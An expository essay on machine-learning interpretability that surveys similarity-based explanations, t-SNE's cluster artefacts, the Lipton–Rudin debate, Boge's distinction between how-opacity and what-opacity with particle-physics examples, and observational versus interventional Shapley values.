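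*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) examines whether similar cases depend on what a network has learned. It tests 14 ways of measuring similarity by ranking the training examples by their similarity to a test example, once with a trained network and once with a network whose parameters are random. If the two rankings are much alike, the training made little difference to them.

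Hanawa and colleagues also checked whether the most similar training example belonged to the same class as the test example. In a separate experiment, which is a good test of weak supervision, they randomly sorted a dataset's classes into two groups, A and B, and labelled each example only with its group. This left the original classes, such as cats and frogs, as hidden subclasses. They then checked whether the most similar training example came from the same hidden subclass as the test example. The table gives average scores for four of the methods, where 1 is perfect. The first three use ordinary distance, and the last uses the angle between gradients.

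| What the method compares | Depends on training? | Same class (ordinary labels) | Same hidden subclass (labels A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Activations of the last hidden layer | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Activations of all hidden layers | Too little to pass | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Gradients of the loss | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Searching for similar cases in the last hidden layer was much better than searching the raw inputs at finding examples of the same class when the network had learned from the ordinary labels, but no better at finding the hidden subclasses when it had learned from the two groups. This is probably because the last layer then only has to separate A from B, and training doesn't reward it for keeping cats and frogs apart if both are in A. Using all the layers worked better, but this method failed the comparison with a random network. The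 neighbours it finds may still be informative about the data, but much of that information may come from the inputs and the network's design rather than from anything the network learned.

The best method compared gradients, which describe how the loss on an example would change if each parameter changed slightly. It passed the comparison with a random network and found the right subclass most often. This supports the second step of Lipton's argument, since a network trained on two crude labels helped to reveal finer groups without anyone having to understand its calculations. But the average score was only modestly higher than for raw inputs, 0.753 compared with 0.644, and individual scores varied widely.

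Visualisation shows how a method can add a pattern of its own. Lipton names t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) as a popular way to plot a network's activations. For each point i, t-SNE gives every other point j a weight that depends on the distance d between them:

P(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood and the sum runs over all points other than i. It combines these weights for each pair of points, and then arranges the points on a flat plot so that similar weights, computed from the plot, match them as closely as possible.

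Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that t-SNE can draw the same plot for very different datasets. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top of the fraction and every term in the sum by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the weights and the plot stay the same. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 10 units apart. With C = 10,000, these distances become about 100.0 and 100.5. The silhouette score, a measure of separation that is near 1 for clear clusters and near 0 for barely separated ones, falls from 0.9 to about 0.005, but t-SNE can still draw the same two neat clusters.

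Bergam and colleagues altered real measurements of 2,638 cells so that the clusters were much weaker, yet the t-SNE plot looked nearly the same. The altered data kept the order of each cell's neighbours, so the plot correctly showed which cells were closest to each other, but not how distinct the groups were. In other tests, t-SNE often drew extreme outliers as part of a cluster, which could make a very unusual patient look ordinary. A researcher who sees clusters in such a plot should therefore measure their separation in the original activations before concluding that they exist, and then check that they correspond to something in the data.

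### Lipton's own warning

Lipton also warned that post-hoc interpretations can mislead, especially if their designers optimise them to please people. The 2018 version describes a system that explains a game-playing program's strategy in words. Its developers trained it to reproduce human players' explanations, so its own may sound plausible without describing how the program decides. People can also give plausible explanations that don't describe how they decided. Journalists and social scientists have found that universities attribute admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real reason is racial discrimination.

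The two claims are compatible, since the same kind of interpretation can inform in some cases and mislead in others. But given the warning, whoever offers an interpretation has the burden of proof. Lipton asks researchers to state what a post-hoc interpretation is for and to show that it achieves this. In the 2018 version, Lipton adds that the literature has no rigorous standard for judging whether explanations in words and pictures are correct. Claims about data are easier to check, because researchers can look for the pattern in new data without using the model.

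Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a stricter procedure in which experts review interpretations, some of them deliberately poor, without knowing which ones the method favours. They cite a study of an inherited heart disease that used an ensemble of decision trees to find genes that act together. The biologists who reviewed its findings also received middling and random combinations of genes, and were not told which were which. A plausible explanation of a finding is not evidence for it if experts can explain a random combination equally well. The highest level of evidence in Sanchez and Yu's scheme is a new experiment that confirms what the interpretation suggested.

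### Where Rudin disagrees

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "explanation" much more narrowly, to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. Such an explanation concerns how the model works, not how the world works. Rudin argues that these explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when.

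Even perfect agreement with a model's predictions would not be enough to show how the model works. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. Rudin would call the journalists' model a "summary of predictions" rather than an explanation.

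Much of Rudin's disagreement with Lipton is about words. Both accept that a post-hoc interpretation may not show how the model works. Rudin concludes that it shouldn't be called an explanation, while Lipton concludes that it may still be useful. If a system gives black defendants higher scores on average, that is worth knowing even if the system never uses race, as long as nobody presents the pattern as the system's reasoning. Rudin's point about faithfulness also isn't an objection to doctors using similar cases to learn about past patients.

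Lipton and Rudin disagree about what people give up by insisting on transparency. Lipton warns that it could reduce predictive power, and that winning doctors' trust with transparent models might conflict with the longer-term goal of improving health care. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth and says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The list is simulatable in Lipton's sense. Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

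Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful columns, such as criminal records and credit histories. But *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review of genetics research, argues that many real problems are too complex for interpretable models and therefore require post-hoc tools. For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities to reach a decision. They perform about as well as the ordinary networks they are based on. The similar cases are part of the calculation, which answers Dodge's objection, but the networks are only partly transparent. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) describes an early design that Rudin helped develop. It measures similarity in a space it has learned, so a user can see which prototype a picture resembles but not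 fully why.

Lipton and Rudin also differ on how to find unknown patterns. Lipton thinks deep networks have an advantage for some kinds of post-hoc interpretation because they learn rich representations that people can plot or cluster, though he concedes that linear models have the better record in studying nature. Rudin prefers interpretable models and replies that they might find the same patterns, citing a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but interpreting the models helped the team correct errors in the dataset and false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

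Rudin expects such models to exist because a finite dataset often allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes an interpretable one. This creates a problem for both approaches, since a pattern found in only one of these models could reflect the choice of model more than the data. Researchers who want to learn about the data should therefore check whether the pattern also appears in other models that predict equally well.

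## How does Boge separate explaining the machine from explaining the world?

Lipton showed that people can learn about data from a model without learning how it works. The philosopher of science Florian Boge went further in 2022, arguing that not knowing how a network works and not knowing what it has found in the data are separate problems, and that someone who has solved both may still lack an explanation of the world.

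### A model that predicts without explaining

Boge began by separating three senses in which people call deep networks "models". A network can be a crude model of a brain, with its units standing for neurons. Its training algorithm can be an abstract model of how humans learn. The trained network can also be a model of patterns in data, that is, a function from inputs to outputs. The first two kinds of model could only help to explain brains or learning, so physicists and doctors have to rely on the function.

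In most scientific models, the parts of the function mean something. Boge gives the example of a damped oscillator, which physicists describe with the equation

d²X/dt² + γ dX/dt + ω²X = 0.

If X is the position of a weight on a spring, γ describes the friction and ω how fast the weight would swing without it. If X is the concentration of a chemical, γ and ω still have a meaning, though a different one. A scientist can work out what more friction would do by raising γ.

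Boge contrasts this with a tiny network that computes "one or the other, but not both". With suitable parameters, its output is

y = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − 2 · max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0),

which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 if both are 0 or both are 1. The inputs could be the truth of two statements or the positions of two switches, and the meaning of the output changes with them. The weights don't acquire a meaning in either case. Dividing everything inside one of the brackets by ten and multiplying the result by ten leaves every output unchanged, so no single weight can stand for a property of the switches.

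Boge calls such a model instrumental, because it makes predictions even though most of its parts have no meaning. Rydberg's formula, 1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²), is an older model that is similar. It gives the wavelengths λ of the light that hydrogen emits, but doesn't explain why hydrogen emits them. Niels Bohr's model of the atom does explain this, because its parts stand for electrons and their orbits. In Boge's view, people can understand a mechanism through a model only if the model has meaningful parts like these.

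One objection is that some parts of trained networks seem to mean something. For example, researchers have found units in image networks that respond to edges. Boge replies that models are tools that people use, so a network doesn't contain a model of its subject until somebody constructs one by interpreting it. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* sets out the case against treating a network's structure as a representation of the world: artificial neurons often respond to mixtures of unrelated features, and some weights may mean nothing. It also cites a reply by the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who holds that networks do represent their targets. The switches example supports Boge's view of single weights, but it doesn't settle whether larger patterns of activation have a stable meaning.

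### How-opacity and what-opacity

Boge uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to people who don't know everything about it that matters to their inquiry. He distinguishes how-opacity, which is not knowing how a network learns and computes its function, from what-opacity, which is not knowing what in the data it has learned to use. In the X-ray case, the network was how-opaque because of its seven million parameters. It was also what-opaque until Zech and colleagues found that it relied on which hospital an X-ray came from.

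Large computer simulations are how-opaque too, since nobody can follow every step of a climate simulation. But Boge thinks they are not what-opaque. Climate modellers start by describing the air, the oceans and the flow of heat, and then write a program based on that description, so whatever makes the simulation succeed is somewhere in the program. Developers of a network instead start with data, let training find a pattern, and must then work out what the pattern has to do with the world.

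Both kinds of opacity concern the same process, the training and use of one network, so Boge calls them two dimensions of a single problem. Boge proposes that two kinds of opacity are independent if researchers can address them with disjoint sets of variables that refer to different features of the process. Some variables, such as weights, activations and training steps, describe the network, and others, such as masses, angles and hospitals, describe what the data are about. To show that the two kinds are independent, Boge therefore needs one study that uses only network variables and another that uses only subject variables, though Boge accepts that most methods use both.

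### Studying how a network learns

For the study of how, Boge chose the work of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They treated each hidden layer T as a single variable and tracked how much information it carried about the input X and the label Y during training. Their measure was mutual information,

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [ p(x,t) / (p(x)p(t)) ],

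which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average.

Their networks were small, with up to seven hidden layers of 12 units or fewer. The inputs were 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 zeros and ones, so identifying a pattern takes 12 bits. The label contained almost exactly one bit of information. A layer that keeps every pattern distinct carries all 12 bits about the input. If it merges the patterns into the right two groups, it carries only about one bit about the input but still has nearly all the information about the label.

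Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the training 50 times from random starting points and saw two phases. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that compression is largely why deep networks do well on new examples instead of just memorising the old ones (overfitting). Boge counts this as a study of how networks learn, not what they learn, because none of it depended on what the patterns stood for.

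The result did not hold in general. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code. Each unit in the original networks applied tanh to its input, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. When the researchers replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the hidden layers did not compress. Networks that did not compress could still do well on new examples.

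The compression came largely from how the information was measured. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had calculated it by sorting each unit's activations into 30 bins between −1 and 1. As training increases the weights, a tanh unit's activation is near −1 or 1 for almost every input, so nearly all the activations fall into the two outermost bins and the measured information drops to about one bit. The network itself has no bins, and the true mutual information is generally infinite when the inputs are continuous and there is no noise.

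Boge knew of this criticism and considered it irrelevant, since a study can be about how networks learn even if its result holds only for some of them. That is enough to classify the study as one about how networks learn, but it only weakly supports the claim that anyone has reduced how-opacity. Saxe and colleagues are a better example for Boge's purpose. They explained the changes in activations by the shape of tanh and the growth of the weights, again without asking what the inputs meant.

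Another of their experiments fits Boge's distinction less well. They gave networks some inputs that mattered to the task and some that didn't, and the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant inputs while gaining information about the relevant ones. Describing this finding requires saying which inputs were relevant, which is a fact about the data. So researchers can study only some aspects of how a network learns separately from what it learns.

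### Studying what a network learns

Boge draws on particle physics for studies of what a model has learned. In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Their classifiers had to separate collisions that produce hypothetical heavy Higgs bosons (the signal) from collisions that produce pairs of top quarks (the background). Both types of collision leave the same kinds of particle in the detector.

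The classifiers received 21 low-level features, mostly the momenta of the particles, or seven high-level features designed by physicists, or all 28. The high-level features were masses of particles that decay before they reach the detector. If a particle decays into B and C, its mass follows from their energies E and momenta p (in units where the speed of light is 1):

m² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|².

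In the signal, these masses cluster around the values for the new bosons, which makes them useful for classification. The table gives each classifier's AUC for ranking signal above background.

| Classifier | Low-level features | High-level features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

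The physicists' masses helped the shallow network a lot and the deep network hardly at all. Baldi and colleagues concluded that deep networks learn the information in the masses without being given them. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because their largest shallow network had slightly more parameters than their largest deep one but reached only 0.790 on the low-level features, compared with 0.888 for the deep one.

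The comparison shows that the deep network had already extracted whatever information the masses could add, but not that it calculates masses. It also did much better with the low-level features than with the masses alone, so it must have used other information too. Baldi and colleagues examined the collisions it selected and found that some had masses that looked more like background. They did not identify what led the network to select them. The network therefore remained partly what-opaque, even though the data came from a simulation that physicists had written.

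The advantage also depends on the problem. In a second test, involving supersymmetric particles, the shallow network scored 0.867 on the low-level features and the best deep network scored 0.876.

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, took the opposite approach and removed information instead of adding it. They called their method data planing, after the woodworker's way of smoothing a surface. Suppose that 40 signal collisions and 40 background collisions fall into two mass bins:

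| | Low mass | High mass |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 10 | 30 |
| Background | 30 | 10 |

The best rule labels every high-mass collision as signal and every low-mass one as background. It is right for 60 of the 80, or 75%. Planing gives each collision a weight inversely proportional to the number of collisions of its own class in its bin. A low-mass signal collision gets a weight of 2 and a high-mass one a weight of 2/3, and the background weights are reversed. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 20. Mass no longer helps predict the class, so any rule based on it is right 50% of the time.

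Planing can also expose hidden information. Suppose the electron flies closer to the beam than the positron does in 60% of the signal collisions in each bin, but in only 40% of the background collisions. In the original data, knowing the direction doesn't help someone who already knows the mass, because the best rule is right 75% of the time with or without it. Planing for mass leaves the 60% and 40% unchanged within each bin, so a rule based on direction is then right 60% of the time. Planing for both mass and direction would reduce that to 50%.

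Chang and colleagues applied the method to simulated collisions in which an ordinary photon or one of two versions of a hypothetical particle produces an electron and a positron. They used a million collisions for each of the three cases. One version of the hypothetical particle interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, which differ in how their spin relates to their motion. A deep network distinguished this version from the photon with an AUC of 0.989. After planing for mass, the AUC fell to 0.494, which is no better than guessing.

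The other version interacts only with left-handed particles. For this version, planing for mass reduced the AUC of a linear network from 0.763 to 0.627, so some information remained. Plots of the planed data suggested that this information was in the difference between how closely the electron and the positron followed the beam. Planing for both mass and this difference left an AUC of 0.524 for the linear network and 0.532 for a deep one. The small remainder may come from further physics or from sorting the data into bins.

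These studies describe what was learned in terms of masses and directions, without describing how any hidden layer developed. What-opacity is therefore independent of how-opacity by Boge's criterion.

### What planing shows about a particular network

In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, a short restatement for a 2025 yearbook, Boge writes that erasing the masses makes the AI fail, which indicates that it must have discovered them itself. This leaves out that Chang and colleagues trained new networks on the planed data. A new network's failure shows that the planed data contain nothing else that a network of this kind can find to separate signal from background, but it doesn't directly show what the original network used.

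The missing step depends on how well the original network performed. If only mass separates signal from background, the best possible score for a collision depends only on its mass. A network with an AUC of 0.989 comes close to the best possible ranking, so its scores must closely follow that function of mass. A linear network trained on the same data reached only 0.746. Mass isn't a weighted sum of the inputs, so this network can't calculate it and must have relied on something loosely related to it. Planing gives the same answer for both networks because that answer describes the data they were trained on.

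The X-ray experiment by Zech and colleagues resembled planing, because giving both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia removed the connection between hospital and label. But they also tested their networks on patients from elsewhere, and the networks trained with unequal rates did worse on these patients. Planing has no equivalent to this test of the trained networks themselves.

Planing also requires someone to guess which quantity to remove. Chang and colleagues say it works best when combined with physical intuition. They illustrate the difficulty with a network of one hidden layer and ten units, trained to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. The network learns a circular boundary but cannot identify it as a circle.

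### From an output to an understanding of the world

Even a researcher who knows what a network uses has not yet explained anything about the world. Boge describes three steps that lead from a network's output to understanding:

1. Before training, researchers conceptualise the inputs and outputs, which means deciding what they stand for.
2. On that basis, they establish what the trained model represents.
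3. Using further background knowledge, they connect what it represents to the mechanisms that produced the data.

In particle physics, physicists first turn electrical signals from the detector into tracks, energies and momenta, and define what counts as signal. They can then show that the network's scores approximate a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a collision would be with and without the new particle. Finally, they can interpret an excess of signal-like collisions as evidence of the particle, because a theory predicts how it would decay. Boge regards these three steps as compatible with Sullivan's account, in which "link uncertainty" means a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target.

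The X-ray network shows that the third step can produce an explanation of something other than the intended subject. The background knowledge that explained the network's reliance on the hospital concerned patient selection and labelling, so the step explained hospital practice rather than anything about the lungs.

In the particle studies the steps were easy because the physicists had written the simulations and knew what to look for. Boge expects the worst difficulties when four conditions hold together:

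- The research is exploratory, with little theory to guide it.
- The network is unsupervised, meaning that it learns without labels.
- It predicts something unexpected.
- Understanding the discovery requires radically new concepts.

Labels matter because they come from people who already have some idea of the subject. Boge's example of learning without labels is the autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then tries to reconstruct them. After training mostly on ordinary particle collisions, it reconstructs unusual ones badly, so a large error marks a collision as an anomaly. Physicists would then know that the collision is unusual, but not necessarily what is unusual about it.

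New concepts can take a long time to develop. Michael Faraday needed two decades to develop the concept of magnetic lines of force, and the physicist Isidor Rabi responded to the discovery of the muon, an unexpected particle, by asking "Who ordered that?" Boge infers that a network might one day find a pattern that today's physics has no concept for, but doesn't give an actual case.

The muon shows that discovery can come before understanding even without AI. But its discoverers could at least describe the tracks it left, whereas a physicist with an unexplained anomaly score may not know which feature of the collision to describe. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, reports that training tends to steer deep networks towards simple representations, which helped in many of the cases it covers. But it also notes that people may find the features a model tracks arbitrary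 even after identifying them.

### Narrow and broad XAI

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, apply the distinction to the whole field of explainable AI (XAI). XAI in the narrow sense explains the AI itself, while XAI in the broad sense covers anything connected with the use of AI, including the real-world reasons why a model succeeds. They cite Rudin for the narrow sense and Lipton for the broad one.

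Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's method belongs only to narrow XAI because it concerns how networks learn, not what they find. Data planing belongs only to broad XAI because it identifies information without showing how a network processes it. LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, belongs to both. Someone debugging a classifier can run LIME on familiar cases to understand its decisions. The same procedure can show someone who trusts the classifier but doesn't understand what it classifies which features of the data go with each prediction, so they can then look for a mechanism behind those features. Boge and Mosig also place Shapley values, saliency maps and counterfactuals in both categories.

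The LIME example shows that the target of an explanation depends on the user's question as well as on the method. It also depends on the assumption, which Boge and Mosig make explicit, that the model is highly reliable. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier highlighted words such as "Posting". This was informative about that collection of posts but would have misled anyone who wanted to learn about religion.

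Data planing is harder to classify. Boge and Mosig write that it explained "which information the model was exploiting" and nothing about the model per se. But which information a model exploits is a fact about the model, and a developer who wants to repair the X-ray network needs to know it. Broad XAI therefore covers both finding out what a network uses and finding out why the world contains it. Zech and colleagues did the first when they showed that the networks relied on the hospital. Someone who read "broad XAI" as "explaining the world" might mistake this finding for a discovery about pneumonia.

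Boge and Mosig guard against that mistake by saying that the output of an XAI method is usually not itself an explanation of the world. Researchers have to interpret the output, which may be a list of features, combine it with background knowledge to form a hypothesis, and then test the hypothesis on new evidence. Boge and Mosig also accept that examining the inside of the model is often the best way to find out what it has learned. They mention a study that plotted a network's activations against known physical quantities, which showed both that the network had learned these quantities and how it encoded them.

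### Is what-opacity peculiar to deep networks?

Several authors have drawn distinctions like Boge's, but not all of them divide opacity in the same way. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses Boge's distinction alongside Sullivan's, which separates internal opacity, about how a model works, from external opacity, about its validity beyond the model. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates learning opacity from prediction opacity. Prediction opacity means not knowing what real-world patterns a network has encoded, and is close to Boge's what-opacity.

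The computer scientist Anders Søgaard proposed two other kinds of opacity in 2024. A network is training-opaque if experts can't tell by inspection how its parameters resulted from the training data, and inference-opaque if they can't tell why, in general, an input leads to an output. Søgaard says these are loosely connected to Boge's two kinds. Inference-opacity covers parts of both of Boge's kinds, since asking why a network produced an output can mean asking about the calculation or about the features that matter.

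Søgaard looked for the causes of opacity by taking a transparent model, such as a small decision tree, adding one property of deep networks and checking whether it stayed transparent. A tree with a million branches is no longer transparent, so size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque. Having parts without an assigned meaning is not enough, because a tree that splits on a combined variable, such as volume times density, is still easy to follow. Hidden units are also combinations of inputs, so if Søgaard is right, the lack of meaning that Boge emphasises becomes a problem only when the combinations are too large to grasp.

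Boge disagrees with Søgaard about size, writing that even in rather small networks it is "not initially clear" what individual units are doing. This doesn't refute Søgaard, because something unclear at first can become clear on inspection. The circle network, with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output, is a better test. Most people would learn nothing from reading its 41 parameters, but they would see the circle at once if the output were plotted for every pair of inputs. The plot works because there are only two inputs and people already have the concept of a circle. Nobody could draw a similar plot for 21 inputs, even if the network had few hidden units. So how hard it is to find out what a network has learned depends on the data and the concepts people have, as well as on the network's size.

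Søgaard also doubts that deep networks are opaque in a distinctive way. Other methods, such as large ensembles, produce models that are just as opaque. The evidence favours Søgaard here. Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse classifier, which relied on a line of text in the corner of the picture, used an older technique rather than a deep network, yet it was a clear case of what-opacity until they studied its heatmaps.

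Boge has since moved some way towards this view. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) concedes that the argument may apply to any machine learning system that combines complex learning with a very flexible function. In the 2025 restatement, Boge calls the new dimension of opacity unique to "AI systems". This weaker claim is more plausible, and the rest of Boge's argument doesn't need the stronger one. The argument depends on the pattern coming from automated fitting to data rather than from a scientist's description of the subject, which is as true of the horse classifier as of a deep network.

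### Can networks put what they find into words?

Boge's 2022 argument also relied on a premise about technology, that networks could not describe in words the concepts behind the features they discover. Scientists would have to interpret those features using only the concepts they already had. In 2024, Boge repeated the point more cautiously, arguing that networks have "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. These are internal structures that often function like concepts but fail in ways that real concepts would not. A network might therefore outsmart scientists on a large and poorly understood dataset and still be unlikely to communicate its findings sensibly. Boge calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem, after Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

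The premise is now out of date as a general statement about deep networks. In Patel and colleagues' work on attribution graphs, a language model labelled groups of learned features and nearly always recovered the intermediate step in an answer. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, proposes research hypotheses in ordinary language. Language models are deep networks, so some deep networks can describe features and suggest what might explain a pattern.

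This weakens Boge's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. An autoencoder trained on collisions still produces only numbers, and a language model that interprets them is a second network, looking at the first from outside. Its description could be wrong in the same way as a human scientist's. If a language model describes a pattern it found itself, its explanation can be plausible without matching the process that led to the answer, as Lipton warns.

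The tests so far also resemble the particle studies, because the researchers already knew what the right answer looked like. For example, the intermediate step in a question about Dallas is Texas, a concept the researchers already had. Boge worries about features for which nobody has a concept yet. A language model learns from human writing, so it may describe such a feature with the nearest familiar idea, as a scientist might. But scientists have always built new concepts out of old words, and Boge's argument doesn't show that a language model couldn't do the same. A convincing test would use a feature that the researchers could not name beforehand, and check whether people can use the language model's description to identify new examples without consulting the network that found the feature.

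## When inputs are correlated, should credit follow the model or the data?

Boge and Mosig count Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a model's output among its inputs, both as explanations of a model and as a means of learning about the world. Which purpose a particular set of Shapley values can serve depends partly on what the calculation assumes about inputs whose values it treats as unknown. If the inputs are independent, the choice of assumption makes no difference. But pixels, genes and medical measurements are usually correlated, and then an input can get no credit under one assumption and almost half of it under another.

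### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint effort. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work. To find employee i's share, imagine all d employees arriving in a random order, note how much the profit rises when i arrives, and average this rise over every possible order:

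φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the people in S arrive before i. The shares add up to the whole profit. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions, such as equal shares for interchangeable employees and nothing for an employee who never changes the profit.

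To explain a model, researchers treat the input features as the employees, and divide up the difference between the output for one case and the average output. But a company can open with half its staff, whereas a network trained on ten measurements can't normally run on five. Somebody has to define v(S), the output when only the inputs in S are known. The two usual definitions are:

- Observational (or conditional): v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], the model's average output over cases that share the known values.
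- Interventional (or marginal): v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], where R stands for the remaining inputs. The known inputs keep their values, and the others come from cases drawn at random from the whole dataset, whether or not they fit.

Suppose the calculation has included a patient's weight but not yet their body mass index. The observational version draws the index only from people of about that weight. The interventional version draws it from anyone, so it may give a very heavy patient the body mass index of a very thin one.

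### A model that ignores one of its inputs

Let f = x₁, so the model ignores x₂. Both inputs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so there is 1 unit of credit to divide.

| Known inputs | Observational v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 0 |
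| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. Among cases with x₂ = 1, the average x₁ is 0.8, so the observational v is 0.8. The interventional version ignores the correlation and uses the overall average of x₁, which is 0. With two inputs there are two possible orders, each with a weight of ½, so the observational credits are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 and φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4.

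The interventional credits are 1 and 0.

The interventional credits measure how the model uses each input. Changing x₂ would not change the output, so x₂ gets no credit. The observational credits measure how much learning an input's value helps someone predict the output. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 should expect an output of 0.8 instead of 0, so x₂ is informative even though the model never uses it.

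*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which two yes-or-no inputs always have the same value. If the model is f = x₁ and both inputs are 1, the output is ½ above average. The observational method gives each input ¼, and the interventional method gives x₁ the full ½. If the model is instead g = x₂, which produces the same output in every case that can occur, the observational credits stay the same, but the interventional method gives the full ½ to x₂. Observational credits are the same for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs, which is why people describe them as following the data.

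Observational credits still divide the model's output, not the true outcome, and f = x₁ might predict nothing well. They describe the outcome Y only if the model predicts as well as its inputs allow, so that f(X) = E[Y | X]. Averaging f over the unknown inputs then gives E[Y | X_S], and the credits divide the expected outcome itself. Martin and Haufe (2026) rely on this identity in *cc-Shapley* to analyse Shapley values without reference to any particular trained model. For real models it holds only approximately, which is another reason to require predictive accuracy, as Murdoch and colleagues do.

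### Deaths, loans and genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the two versions should depend on the application. They tested this on linear models, for which the interventional credit is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the input's weight times its difference from its average. To calculate the observational credits, they assumed the inputs followed a joint normal distribution.

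Chen, Janizek and colleagues first used data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional method gave body mass index no credit. The observational method gave it some, and gave the other inputs less, because body mass index is correlated with inputs the model uses. They suggest using the observational method to detect bias, since a model that never sees a sensitive trait may still depend on it through correlated inputs, but note that checking the correlations directly would also work.

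The second test used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending company, and a model that predicted whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the inputs by each type of Shapley value, then followed each ranking, setting one input at a time to its average value, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

This result follows almost directly from the formula. The model was a logistic regression, so setting an input to its average changes the log odds of default by exactly the interventional credit, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). No other ranking could have lowered the log odds faster. The test shows that observational credits can lead an applicant to change inputs that the model barely uses. But it measures the bank's score, not the applicant's ability to repay, and it assumes that people can change one input without changing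 the others.

For the third test, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and ranked the genes by the average size of their observational credits and, separately, of their interventional credits. Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than a random ranking would, and the observational ranking found more than the interventional one at each position in the list.

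The reason is how the Lasso treats correlated genes. If two genes have identical measurements, weights of 1 and 0 predict as well as weights of ½ and ½, and the penalty is 1 either way. In practice the Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and it may drop the one that matters. Interventional credits reproduce that choice, whereas observational credits spread to the dropped genes, so the one that matters has a better chance of ranking near the top.

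Chen, Janizek and colleagues got a similar improvement by replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, which also penalises the squares of the weights. The squares add up to 1 for weights of 1 and 0 but only ½ for two weights of ½, so the elastic net tends to spread weight across correlated inputs. Interventional credits for this model recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional credits for the Lasso, and about as many as the observational credits. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop.

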